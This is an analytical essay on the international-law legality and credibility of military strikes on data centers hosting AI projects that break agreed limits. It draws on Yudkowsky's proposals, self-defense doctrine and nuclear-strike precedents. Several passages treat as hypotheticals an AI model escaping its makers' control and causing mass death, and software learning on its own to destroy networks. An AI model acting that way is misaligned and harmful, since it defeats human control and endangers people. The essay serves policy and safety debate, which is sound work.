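# Military force against AI projects that break international limits: legality and credibility

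## The proposal to bomb data centers, and the terms needed to judge it

Developers train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers, buildings that house many thousands of specialized chips. Some researchers fear that this training will eventually produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that people would be unable to control it. They want states to agree on limits. Those states would need a way to deal with any state that cheats or never joins, and since 2023 a few writers have proposed military force. Other states would warn the offender and, if it carried on, destroy the data center. Whether states may lawfully do this, or even threaten it, is a separate question from whether anyone would believe the threat, and the answer to one may be yes while the answer to the other is no.

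### The 2023 essay and its clarifications

The best-known version of the proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On March 29, 2023, he published an essay in TIME called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He thought that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

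He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this computation, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing power. To enforce the halt, he argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to state explicitly that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

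Under that proposal, a country would trigger the use of force by building a cluster, possibly long before anyone there had trained a dangerous system, and even if it had made no promises to anyone.

Two days later Yudkowsky clarified that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a coalition should destroy the data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply, so the risk was that the other side would start a nuclear exchange. He imagined Britain, the United States and China allied against a large Russian cluster, and argued that the allies should announce their intentions well in advance, so that Russia would not expect them to back down.

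He returned to the subject in April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. His institute had by then published a draft treaty, which he summarized as mainly requiring specialized chips to be collected in a limited number of data centers that would run only under international supervision. His example of a violator was now North Korea, which he said had around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he argued, diplomats should tell its leaders to shut the data center down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but he did not think that possibility should prevent the attack. Other writers had by then proposed related schemes, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

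### The dispute over "violence"

Critics read the essay as nuclear brinkmanship or as a call for violence. An early example of the first reading, Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* (2023), wrongly told readers that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. He had ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which a hurried reader could mistake for a call to make nuclear threats. Vice also objected that if either the United States or China bombed a data center on the other's soil, the result would be war, and this objection holds even if the bomb is conventional. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that his plan puts the two countries on the same side, but the risk of war would remain with any nuclear power that stayed out.

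The accusation that Yudkowsky had called for violence returned in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), a recorded debate with the AI engineer John Alioto, Liron Shapira recalled that the investor Marc Andreessen had made the accusation in 2023 and repeated it after the attack. Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent, defended the essay. He argued that anyone who proposes an enforced law accepts that a person who defies it to the end will meet force, and that nobody describes every such proposal as a call for violence. Yudkowsky had made the same argument. He said that this sort of state force comes from a few known sources, and that people can predict and avoid it, unlike an attack by a man with a firebomb. A citizen who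 pays his taxes, for example, knows that nobody will shoot him over them.

The two debaters agreed about vigilantes. Alioto said that Yudkowsky had never urged anyone to commit a crime and bore no blame for the attack. Yudkowsky opposes such attacks on practical as well as moral grounds. If one company collapsed, he wrote, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, and work on AI would go on. Alioto objected that an airstrike is violent even when it is lawful, and that publishing the idea in a magazine invites misreading. The two spent much of the hour on definitions.

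His better objection concerned states that never signed. Suppose France stayed out of the treaty and built a large data center in Paris. The passage in TIME makes no exception for allies or civilian surroundings, and it doesn't require the coalition to vote before bombing. Shapira conceded part of this, saying it would be internationally lawless if only the United States and China made the agreement and then struck France or Russia for ignoring it.

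The defense of the proposal relies on a comparison with domestic law, which binds a burglar whether or not he agreed to it, but a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. Most treaties don't rest on armed force even among their members, who rely far more on sanctions, loss of benefits and the prospect that others will stop complying too. Yudkowsky conceded in his 2023 clarification that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called a threat against outsiders "extraordinary". He defended it as necessary because, on his premises, a ban that left out one country able to build superintelligence would save nobody.

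So when he describes the airstrike as lawful force, he means states would carry it out under rules everyone knew beforehand. International lawyers use "lawful" more narrowly, and by their definition a government can announce a bombing years ahead, carry it out in an orderly way, and still break the law.

### What a strike could hit

An AI project is an effort by a company or state to train or run an advanced AI system. It includes people, chips, software and model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. The chips and the processing capacity they provide are called compute. The chips sit in a building and need a great deal of electricity. Bombs are effective against some parts of a project and nearly useless against the rest.

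The buildings are the easiest part of an AI project to attack. Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes data centers as big, immobile and mostly above ground, which makes them hard to hide or defend. They have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the developers of one campus in the United Arab Emirates originally planned for ten square miles. An attacker can stop a data center without destroying it. When Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain in March 2026, the harm included lost power and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Cutting the electricity alone would also halt the work, though the chips could run again once power returned.

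Destroying a project's chips sets it back for longer if the owner cannot easily buy more. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers that housed the three supercomputers of the Russian internet company Yandex. The supercomputers ran on A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and Martin expected Russia to have trouble replacing them. An owner who could buy chips freely would lose only the money and time needed to replace them. Yudkowsky also regards chips, rather than land or talent, as the scarce resource, which is why his plan combines the airstrike with tracking every GPU. If the coalition did not control the supply of chips, the project could rebuild and the coalition might have to bomb it again.

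Data is much harder to destroy. Amazon concluded in September 2026 that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers nonetheless resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach and copy. Model weights can be copied in the same way. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Developers also save copies at intervals during training, so an interrupted run need not start over. Anyone who holds a copy still needs compute to use it, but that compute can be in another country.

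Knowledge also survives a strike. The attack may kill people who work in the building, but the methods are recorded in papers and code, and engineers elsewhere know them. Yudkowsky argues against his more violent admirers that if the researcher about to make the next advance died by accident, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

All this favors striking early, before a project has finished training and sent copies abroad. But a state that strikes early also has the least evidence of an attack to defend against, which makes the strike harder to justify legally as self-defense.

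### When states may use force

The basic rule is in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Members must not use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the UN. An airstrike on a data center in another country without that country's consent is clearly a use of force.

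The Charter leaves two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. An armed attack is a grave use of force, more serious than a border incident. The defending state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the steps needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. On any ordinary reading, building a data center is not an armed attack. A government that wanted to bomb one in self-defense would have to argue that it may act before an attack occurs, and that what the data center might one day produce counts as an attack.

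The other exception is authorization by the Security Council, and it fits the proposal better. Under Article 39 the Council can find a "threat to the peace" even where no attack has occurred, and in principle it could treat an unmonitored AI project as such a threat. It can then order sanctions and, if it considers them inadequate, authorize military action under Article 42. But a decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council is deciding on force. The United States could therefore veto action against a data center in Virginia, and China could veto action against one in Guizhou, so this route is realistic only against a state that no permanent member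 wants to protect.

These rules make up the law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*), which governs when a state may resort to force. The law of armed conflict (*jus in bello*) governs how each side may fight and what it may hit, regardless of who is in the right. A strike must comply with both. Even if the Security Council authorized force against a rogue project, a pilot who deliberately bombed the engineers' apartment block would commit a crime. An aggressor that carefully hit only military bases would still be fighting a war it had no right to start.

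Lawyers and strategists also distinguish two kinds of strike by timing. A preemptive strike answers an attack believed to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on June 5, 1967, while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive strike targets a danger that may arise later. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and could not have used one for years. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent and wrote that states should "preemptively" destroy the data center, but by the usual definitions he was describing a preventive strike, which has a considerably weaker legal case.

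### Lawful threats and believable threats

Yudkowsky hopes the threat of an airstrike will be enough, so that nobody ever has to launch one. The proposal would still be subject to Article 2(4), which covers threats as well as the use of force. The leading authority on this is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The Court held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be illegal for any reason. It added that declaring a readiness to use force is not always a "threat", and that this depends on various factors. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but none of the governments that argued before the Court, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, claimed a right to threaten force that would be illegal to use.

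In the opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to say whether nuclear weapons would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" with a state's survival at stake. The vote was seven to seven, decided by the president's casting vote. The judges were considering which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself. They did not suggest that fear for survival creates that entitlement, though those who believe that AI endangers everyone may be tempted to read the passage that way.

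The legality of a red line, a declared limit whose crossing is supposed to bring a stated response, therefore depends on whether the threatened strike would be legal. Its credibility depends on whether the target thinks that the other side can find and destroy the site and would accept the consequences. Yudkowsky wants the line drawn as bluntly as possible, and cites a view of 1939 on which Hitler mistook the polite wording of Britain's warnings over Poland for weakness. Blunt wording may well help a threat to deter, but it also makes it harder for the government that issued the threat to deny having made it.

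A threat can be lawful and still fail to convince. If the Security Council authorized the destruction of a data center in North Korea, the leadership there might reasonably doubt that any country would risk nuclear retaliation to carry it out. An unlawful threat can also be credible. In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reported, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if fighting resumed. Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centers in March, so companies in the Gulf could believe him whether or not such an attack would be legal.

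## Self-defense before an attack: what counts as imminent

Suppose a government learns that a rival's defense ministry will finish a training run in three months, in breach of an agreed limit. The government's scientists fear that the finished model could escape its makers' control and kill huge numbers of people abroad. Nobody knows whether the ministry will deploy it, and a veto has blocked action by the Security Council. The government wants to bomb the data center before the run ends. Unless the broken agreement itself permits force, which is a separate question, the government must justify the strike as self-defense under Article 51. Lawyers have long disagreed about how early the article's words "if an armed attack occurs" allow a state to act.

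### How early a state may strike

The strictest reading allows force only once an attack is under way, though the victim may shoot down a missile before it lands. Ian Brownlie defended this reading in the 1960s, and Olivier Corten has done so more recently. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". On this reading the government could not strike, because the rival has not started to attack anyone.

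A more permissive reading comes from a dispute over the American steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837 the boat was carrying men and supplies to Canadian rebels who held an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed the river at night, seized the boat at its dock in New York State, set it on fire and sent it drifting toward the falls. At least one American died. In April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British minister in Washington that Britain would have to show that its need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" and that its forces had done nothing excessive. The British envoy Lord Ashburton accepted this standard in 1842, though he thought Britain had met it, and he regretted that nobody had apologized sooner.

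Many lawyers now use Webster's wording, known as the Caroline formula, as the test for acting against an attack that has not begun. It is an odd precedent for this because Webster wrote a century before the Charter, when states could still lawfully go to war, and the rebels were already fighting when the British crossed the river. Marco Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that scholars still debate whether customary law allows any self-defense before an attack. If it does, he argues, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that the victim has no time to try anything else. Commentators seem more comfortable with the idea than states are. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, published on Articles of War, a blog run from West Point, describes broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an impending attack.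 The International Court of Justice has so far avoided the question. Whatever the answer, a government with three months to deliberate would fail Webster's test.

After September 11, 2001, some governments and scholars decided that the formula gave too little protection against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Nicholas Tsagourias makes their case in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, arguing that where waiting could be catastrophic, imminence should be judged by the whole context and not only by how soon the attack will come. In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed factors that include how immediate the threat is, how likely an attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender is likely to get another good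 chance to stop it. He was writing about attacks by non-state groups, and critics objected that he had generalized from the practice of a few powerful states. The US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, nonetheless used the same factors in a 2016 speech, and the attorneys general of Britain and Australia endorsed them in 2017. In the debate over Egan's speech, the legal website Just Security pointed out that "imminent" more commonly means "impending" than "very soon".

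Some of Bethlehem's factors would favor the government. The harm it fears is enormous, and the model may be much harder to stop once the ministry has made copies. But the rival has no record of attacks, and the scientists disagree about the probability. Bethlehem also required a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack was imminent.

In 2003, the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt proposed a test that depends even less on how soon the attack is expected. His *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025) sets out the conditions again. The adversary must be irrevocably committed to an attack and capable of carrying it out, and the defender must be facing its last window of opportunity to protect itself. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and sees no legal basis for it without Security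 Council authorization. He writes in *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*, also in Articles of War, that the United States adopted the approach well over a decade ago.

In *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), Kevin Jon Heller replies that at most four states support Schmitt's test (the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel), against the 120 in the Non-Aligned Movement. The movement's joint communiqué is weaker evidence of each member's view than 120 separate statements would be. Still, customary law requires general practice that states accept as law, and four states cannot create it against such wide opposition.

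Heller also objects that the test can be stretched. In 2022, when Schmitt rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, he required an actual capability to attack. In 2025, writing about Israel's strike on Iran, he thought it reasonable to count a capability that a state would probably acquire in the near term. Heller asks whether "near term" means a week, a month or a year. Three months might well qualify, so the government in the example could perhaps meet the conditions on capability and the last window of opportunity. It would still have no evidence of intent. A ministry that has threatened nobody, and may never deploy its model, has not committed itself to an attack.

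The Bush administration went further than Schmitt, arguing in its National Security Strategy of September 2002 that the United States should act against rogue states and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this preemption, but by the usual definitions it included prevention. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised that month that international law recognized no right to preempt dangers beyond an imminent attack. Both governments based their legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. In 2004 a UN panel considered the case of a state that acquires the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent, and concluded that its neighbors should take their evidence to the Council. The 2002 doctrine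 comes closest to permitting the strike on the data center, but it was meant for enemies who wanted to attack, and the scientists in the example are worried about an accident.

### Whether an AI catastrophe would be an armed attack

These tests all concern the timing of an armed attack, so the government must first show that what it fears would be an armed attack. That would not be very hard if the ministry planned to use its model to bring down another country's air traffic control and crash its planes, since the Charter's rules apply whatever the weapon. It would be much harder if an AI system escaped its makers and caused mass death without any state intending an attack.

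The leading definition of an armed attack comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which separated armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) takes this to mean that intentions do not matter. A disaster that killed millions would be large enough by that measure. But the Court was discussing armed bands that a state sends across a border and had no reason to consider whether an accident could be an attack. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and no government treated it as an armed attack by the Soviet Union.

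The Court came closer to the question of intent in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and, later, a mine damaged an American warship. The Court rejected the American claim of self-defense, noting among other things that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometers away, could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, and that nobody had shown that Iran laid certain mines specifically to harm American ships. Some lawyers infer that an armed attack must be aimed at the state that claims to be its victim. Others think the Court was only weighing evidence. Either way, the judgment gives little help to a government that fears an AI system nobody has aimed at anyone.

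Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, offers the government more support. He argues that a state can breach Article 2(4) without meaning to use force against the state it hits, though most scholars who have considered the point disagree. He points out that when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China complained of a breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". Australia and New Zealand now judge cyber operations by their "intended or reasonably expected" effects.

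Buchan would replace intention with two tests of causation. The state's conduct must have been necessary for the harm to occur, and a reasonable state in its position must have been able to foresee the harm. He applies this to software that a state sends to copy data from another country's networks, but that learns on its own to delete the data or shut the networks down. Buchan would hold the state responsible for the damage if it released the software without being reasonably confident of how it would behave. The same rule could reasonably apply to a defense ministry that deployed an AI model it did not understand.

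That would not entitle anyone to bomb the ministry first. Buchan is interpreting the ban on force in Article 2(4), and not every breach of that ban is an armed attack that permits self-defense, although the United States does not accept the distinction. His examples involve states that use AI systems against or inside other countries, whereas the ministry is training a model at home. He also argues that a state has not used force until harm occurs, even if it has sent an AI-enabled weapon into foreign territory. If that is not yet force, an unfinished model in the ministry's own data center cannot be. His rule would determine who is to blame after a disaster, and even then someone would have to show that the disaster was foreseeable when experts disagreed about the risk.

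Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen reach a similar conclusion more quickly in Articles of War's 2024 *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out a response in self-defense. But they were writing about military and economic competition, and someone who expects AI to escape human control could say they never considered the relevant danger.

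### The other conditions

The government must also connect the attack to the state it wants to bomb. A defense ministry is an organ of its state, so the state is responsible for what the ministry does, even if officials exceed their orders. Attribution is harder for private companies. An escaped model is neither an official nor a soldier, so the government would have to show that the state was responsible for the decision to train or deploy it, and that this decision caused the deaths. The government would also carry the burden of proof. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States could not prove to the Court's satisfaction that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine that damaged its warship.

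If the government got this far, it would still have trouble showing that an attack was imminent. Training will end in three months, but the ministry might then never deploy the model, or might use it for years without incident. The government could say that this is its last chance to act before copies spread, and it might be right, but that wouldn't be evidence that an attack will happen. The government also couldn't easily excuse an honest mistake. Lawyers who would excuse one mostly have rapid decisions in mind, such as the one made in 1988 by the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner after taking it for a fighter.

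If a low probability were enough whenever the possible harm was very great, a state could bomb nearly any advanced AI project, including an ally's, on evidence that nobody would accept for an ordinary attack. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, and a chance of one in ten thousand still amounts to 800,000. In a related argument about nuclear weapons, Schmitt does give weight to the size of the harm, and he thinks an existential threat earns a state more leeway.

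Force must also be necessary. According to Roscini, a state need not have tried every peaceful measure, but it must reasonably expect that those it hasn't tried would fail. The Court in *Oil Platforms* called the requirement strict and objective and left the state no discretion. Three months allows time for negotiation, sanctions and demands for inspection, and perhaps for sabotage that falls short of force. The bombing also has to work. Destroying one building won't prevent the disaster if the ministry keeps a nearly finished copy elsewhere, or if a third country is only a few months behind. A government whose own companies are training similar models would find it particularly hard to argue that a strike would work, because by its own account the danger would remain afterward.

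Proportionality is the easiest condition to meet. Roscini reports that most scholars compare the response with what is needed to stop the attack, not with the damage the attack does. One raid on a data center would probably be proportionate by either measure if the alternative really were mass death. A long campaign would be harder to defend. A state must stop once it has averted the attack, and it may not use self-defense to punish the other side or for general deterrence. But engineers would still know how to train the model after each raid, so the state could claim a right to keep bombing indefinitely.

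### The plea of necessity

A government that cannot show an armed attack might instead use a separate plea, also called necessity, that excuses a state for breaking an international obligation in an emergency. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the emergency, or if the obligation it broke rules the plea out.

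Necessity seems at first to suit AI accidents better than self-defense does, because it doesn't require an attacker. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. When salvage attempts failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Nobody protested, and the Commission cites the incident as an example of necessity. It also thought that the *Caroline* affair had really been about necessity, though the law was very different then. Necessity also has a looser timing requirement. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a distant peril may be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable. That would make the three months less of a problem, but the government would still not know whether the ministry will deploy the model.

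Necessity is much harder to invoke for bombing another country than for bombing a stranded tanker. Under Article 26, it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm (a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement), such as the ban on aggression. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory. Some lawyers argue that only grave uses of force breach the peremptory norm, so a small raid might escape Article 26. A necessity plea would probably still fail under Article 25, because every state has an essential interest in keeping foreign bombers out of its territory and the Charter already specifies the emergencies in which states may use force. If the government had been racing its rival to build the same technology, it would also have contributed to the situation, which is another ground for rejecting the plea.

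### Extending self-defense to accidents

Someone who wants to extend self-defense to catastrophic accidents could accept nearly all of this and argue that the rule should change. States kept the right of self-defense so that they could save themselves from destruction, and an accident could destroy them just as an attack could. International law can leave ordinary accidents to compensation because someone usually survives to claim it. The word "accident" may also understate a ministry's responsibility if it carries on after credible warnings. Lawyers can already treat a state as intending a result that it knows is virtually certain, and the extension would cover a state that knowingly runs a smaller risk of a far greater harm. Buchan's work gives this argument a legal starting point. If states no longer consider whether force was intentional when they decide who broke Article 2(4), they have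 less reason to require intention under Article 51.

The new rule would need tight limits, or states could use it to justify bombing nuclear reactors and virology laboratories. It might apply only to irreversible harm that threatens a state's survival, and only after an independent international body had found that loss of control was likely. It might also require that the project's owner had refused inspection and ignored a final warning, and that the attacker held its own projects to the same standard. Under these limits, the government in the example could not strike yet, because its only evidence is its own scientists' fears.

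Heller's objection to the last-window test would apply here too. He argues that a test without clear limits leads some states to misjudge their rivals' intentions in good faith and gives other states a pretext for aggression. If a state no longer had to show that its target had hostile intent, two rivals with similar projects could each claim the right to bomb the other. An independent finding would reduce that danger, but no international body has the authority to make one. States would have to create both the body and the rule, most likely by treaty.

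## How states received the strikes on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear sites

States can loosen the rules on self-defense without a treaty if enough of them accept a wider practice as lawful. No state has yet bombed a data center out of fear of the AI model inside it, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, where the attacker feared what the other side might one day build. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

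### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor southeast of Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had reported no violation. Israel thought the inspections were too weak to stop Iraq from making plutonium for bombs. It also argued that bombing the reactor after it started up would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so it had to act before then. People who want to strike an AI project before it finishes training make a similar argument.

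Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that his country had used its inherent right of self-defense, and that the scope of this right had grown as weapons became more destructive. On June 19 the Council nonetheless voted fifteen to none for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution also called on Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof". That wording is a problem for any plan to stop AI projects by threats alone. Finally, the resolution called on Israel, which had never joined the NPT, to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

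The United States voted for the resolution on narrow grounds. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the wording with Iraq's foreign minister and kept sanctions out of it. She said her government thought Israel had broken the Charter solely because it had not exhausted peaceful means. That left open whether Washington would object to a state bombing a reactor after diplomacy had failed. The United States also held up a delivery of F-16s to Israel for about two months. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, made no such reservation about the raid's illegality and called it a grave breach of international law.

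Opinion of the raid softened after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and inspectors found a large secret weapons program. In 1991 the US defense secretary, Dick Cheney, gave the general who had commanded Israel's air force a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the Gulf War easier. Cheney did not propose a new rule, however. Scholars still argue about whether the raid slowed Iraq's program or drove it underground. The Security Council has never withdrawn Resolution 487. Iran cited it in June 2025 (The New Region, *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites*, 2025), and Iran's foreign minister cited it again the following spring (Araghchi, 2026).

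Some lawyers have since defended the raid on other grounds. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein argued that Israel and Iraq had been at war since 1948, so the raid continued that war and needed no new justification. He defended the 2007 strike on Syria in much the same way. This argument is useful to Israel but dangerous for its neighbors, since Israeli and Iraqi forces had last fought each other eight years before the raid. It would not justify a strike between two AI rivals that have never fought each other.

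### Al Kibar, 2007

In April 2007 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, brought the White House photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The building looked like a copy of the reactor that had produced plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Syria belonged to the NPT but had told the IAEA nothing about the building.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy the Syrian site. American analysts were highly confident that it was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. In July, Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say the site was part of a weapons program. He preferred to expose the reactor and put diplomatic pressure on Syria. He had good reason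 to be careful, because the United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist.

Israel bombed the Syrian reactor on the night of September 5 and refused to discuss it. Olmert's advisers thought that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would feel less pressure to retaliate if Israel did not humiliate him in public. Assad took the opportunity to play down the attack. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, and Assad later told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building. He could not have said more without admitting to an undeclared reactor. His government cleared away the wreckage and put up another building on the site.

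North Korea condemned Israel's raid on the Syrian site, but few other governments did, and the Security Council took no action. After the United States published its intelligence on the site in April 2008, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, criticized Israel for bombing it before his inspectors could see it and complained that nobody had given the agency the evidence in time. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council the next month, but the Council again took no action. Israel admitted the attack in March 2018, when its ministers presented it as a warning to Iran.

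States' silence about the 2007 strike on Syria's reactor does not clearly show that they accepted it as lawful. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. In September 2007 most governments did not know what Israel had hit, and Syria was playing the incident down. Lack of information is a weaker explanation for silence after April 2008, when the American account was public. Even then, Israel had not claimed a legal right to bomb the reactor, so there was hardly a legal claim for other states to accept.

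Terry Gill, a professor of military law writing for Articles of War, doesn't think that silence or a polite expression of "understanding" from other states counts toward a new rule. He would include Al Kibar among a few attacks that other states might excuse even though they were unlawful. An attacker's own silence can also count against it. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice treated a state's failure to make the report that Article 51 requires as a sign that the state may not have believed it was acting in self-defense.

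The silence that followed the strike on Al Kibar would be hard to repeat after a strike on a data center. An American research institute identified the Al Kibar site on commercial satellite images within two months, but the silence lasted because neither Israel nor Syria would confirm what had happened, and because the reactor had no customers. A commercial data center may have thousands of customers, in many countries, who would notice an outage within minutes. Its owner would have to explain the loss to insurers and shareholders, and satellite companies now photograph most of the Earth's land every day.

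A secret military data center would be a better candidate for a strike that both sides deny, particularly if its owner had filled it with smuggled chips in breach of an agreement. The owner would then have something to hide, as Assad did, and might blame the damage on an electrical fire. But a government can't claim to be enforcing a public agreement while it denies the attack. Yudkowsky wants everyone to know the rule and the penalty beforehand, and a raid that both sides deny would warn only those with good intelligence services.

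### Iran, June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection obligations. Since 2019, Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites, and the agency could not verify that none of it had gone into weapons. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. In March, the US director of national intelligence had said that Iran was not building one, but that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

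Israel attacked the next day. In the first wave, about 200 aircraft, along with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran, struck nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet in Oman on June 15. Instead, the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

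Israel explained its strikes on Iran to the Security Council in Danon and Sa'ar's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). The foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called the threat existential and imminent, cited the IAEA board's finding, and wrote that reliable intelligence showed Iran speeding up secret weapons work. He added that Iran had attacked Israel with missiles in 2024 and through allied armed groups for years. Just Security pointed out that he named neither Article 51 nor the right of self-defense.

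Sa'ar borrowed the language of Michael Schmitt's last-window test but applied it to the acquisition of weapons. He wrote that Israel had taken its last chance "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons", whereas Schmitt's test concerns the last chance to stop an attack. Nearly all the legal difficulty comes from this difference, because a state that acquires a weapon has not necessarily decided to use it.

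The United States did invoke Article 51, in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). The acting ambassador, Dorothy Shea, wrote that her government had acted in collective self-defense of Israel, so the American case could be no stronger than the Israeli one. She said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. She argued that, given Iran's record, it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that it would not use a nuclear device. This argument requires the target to prove that it would never attack, and a government afraid of superintelligence could make nearly the same argument about an AI project.

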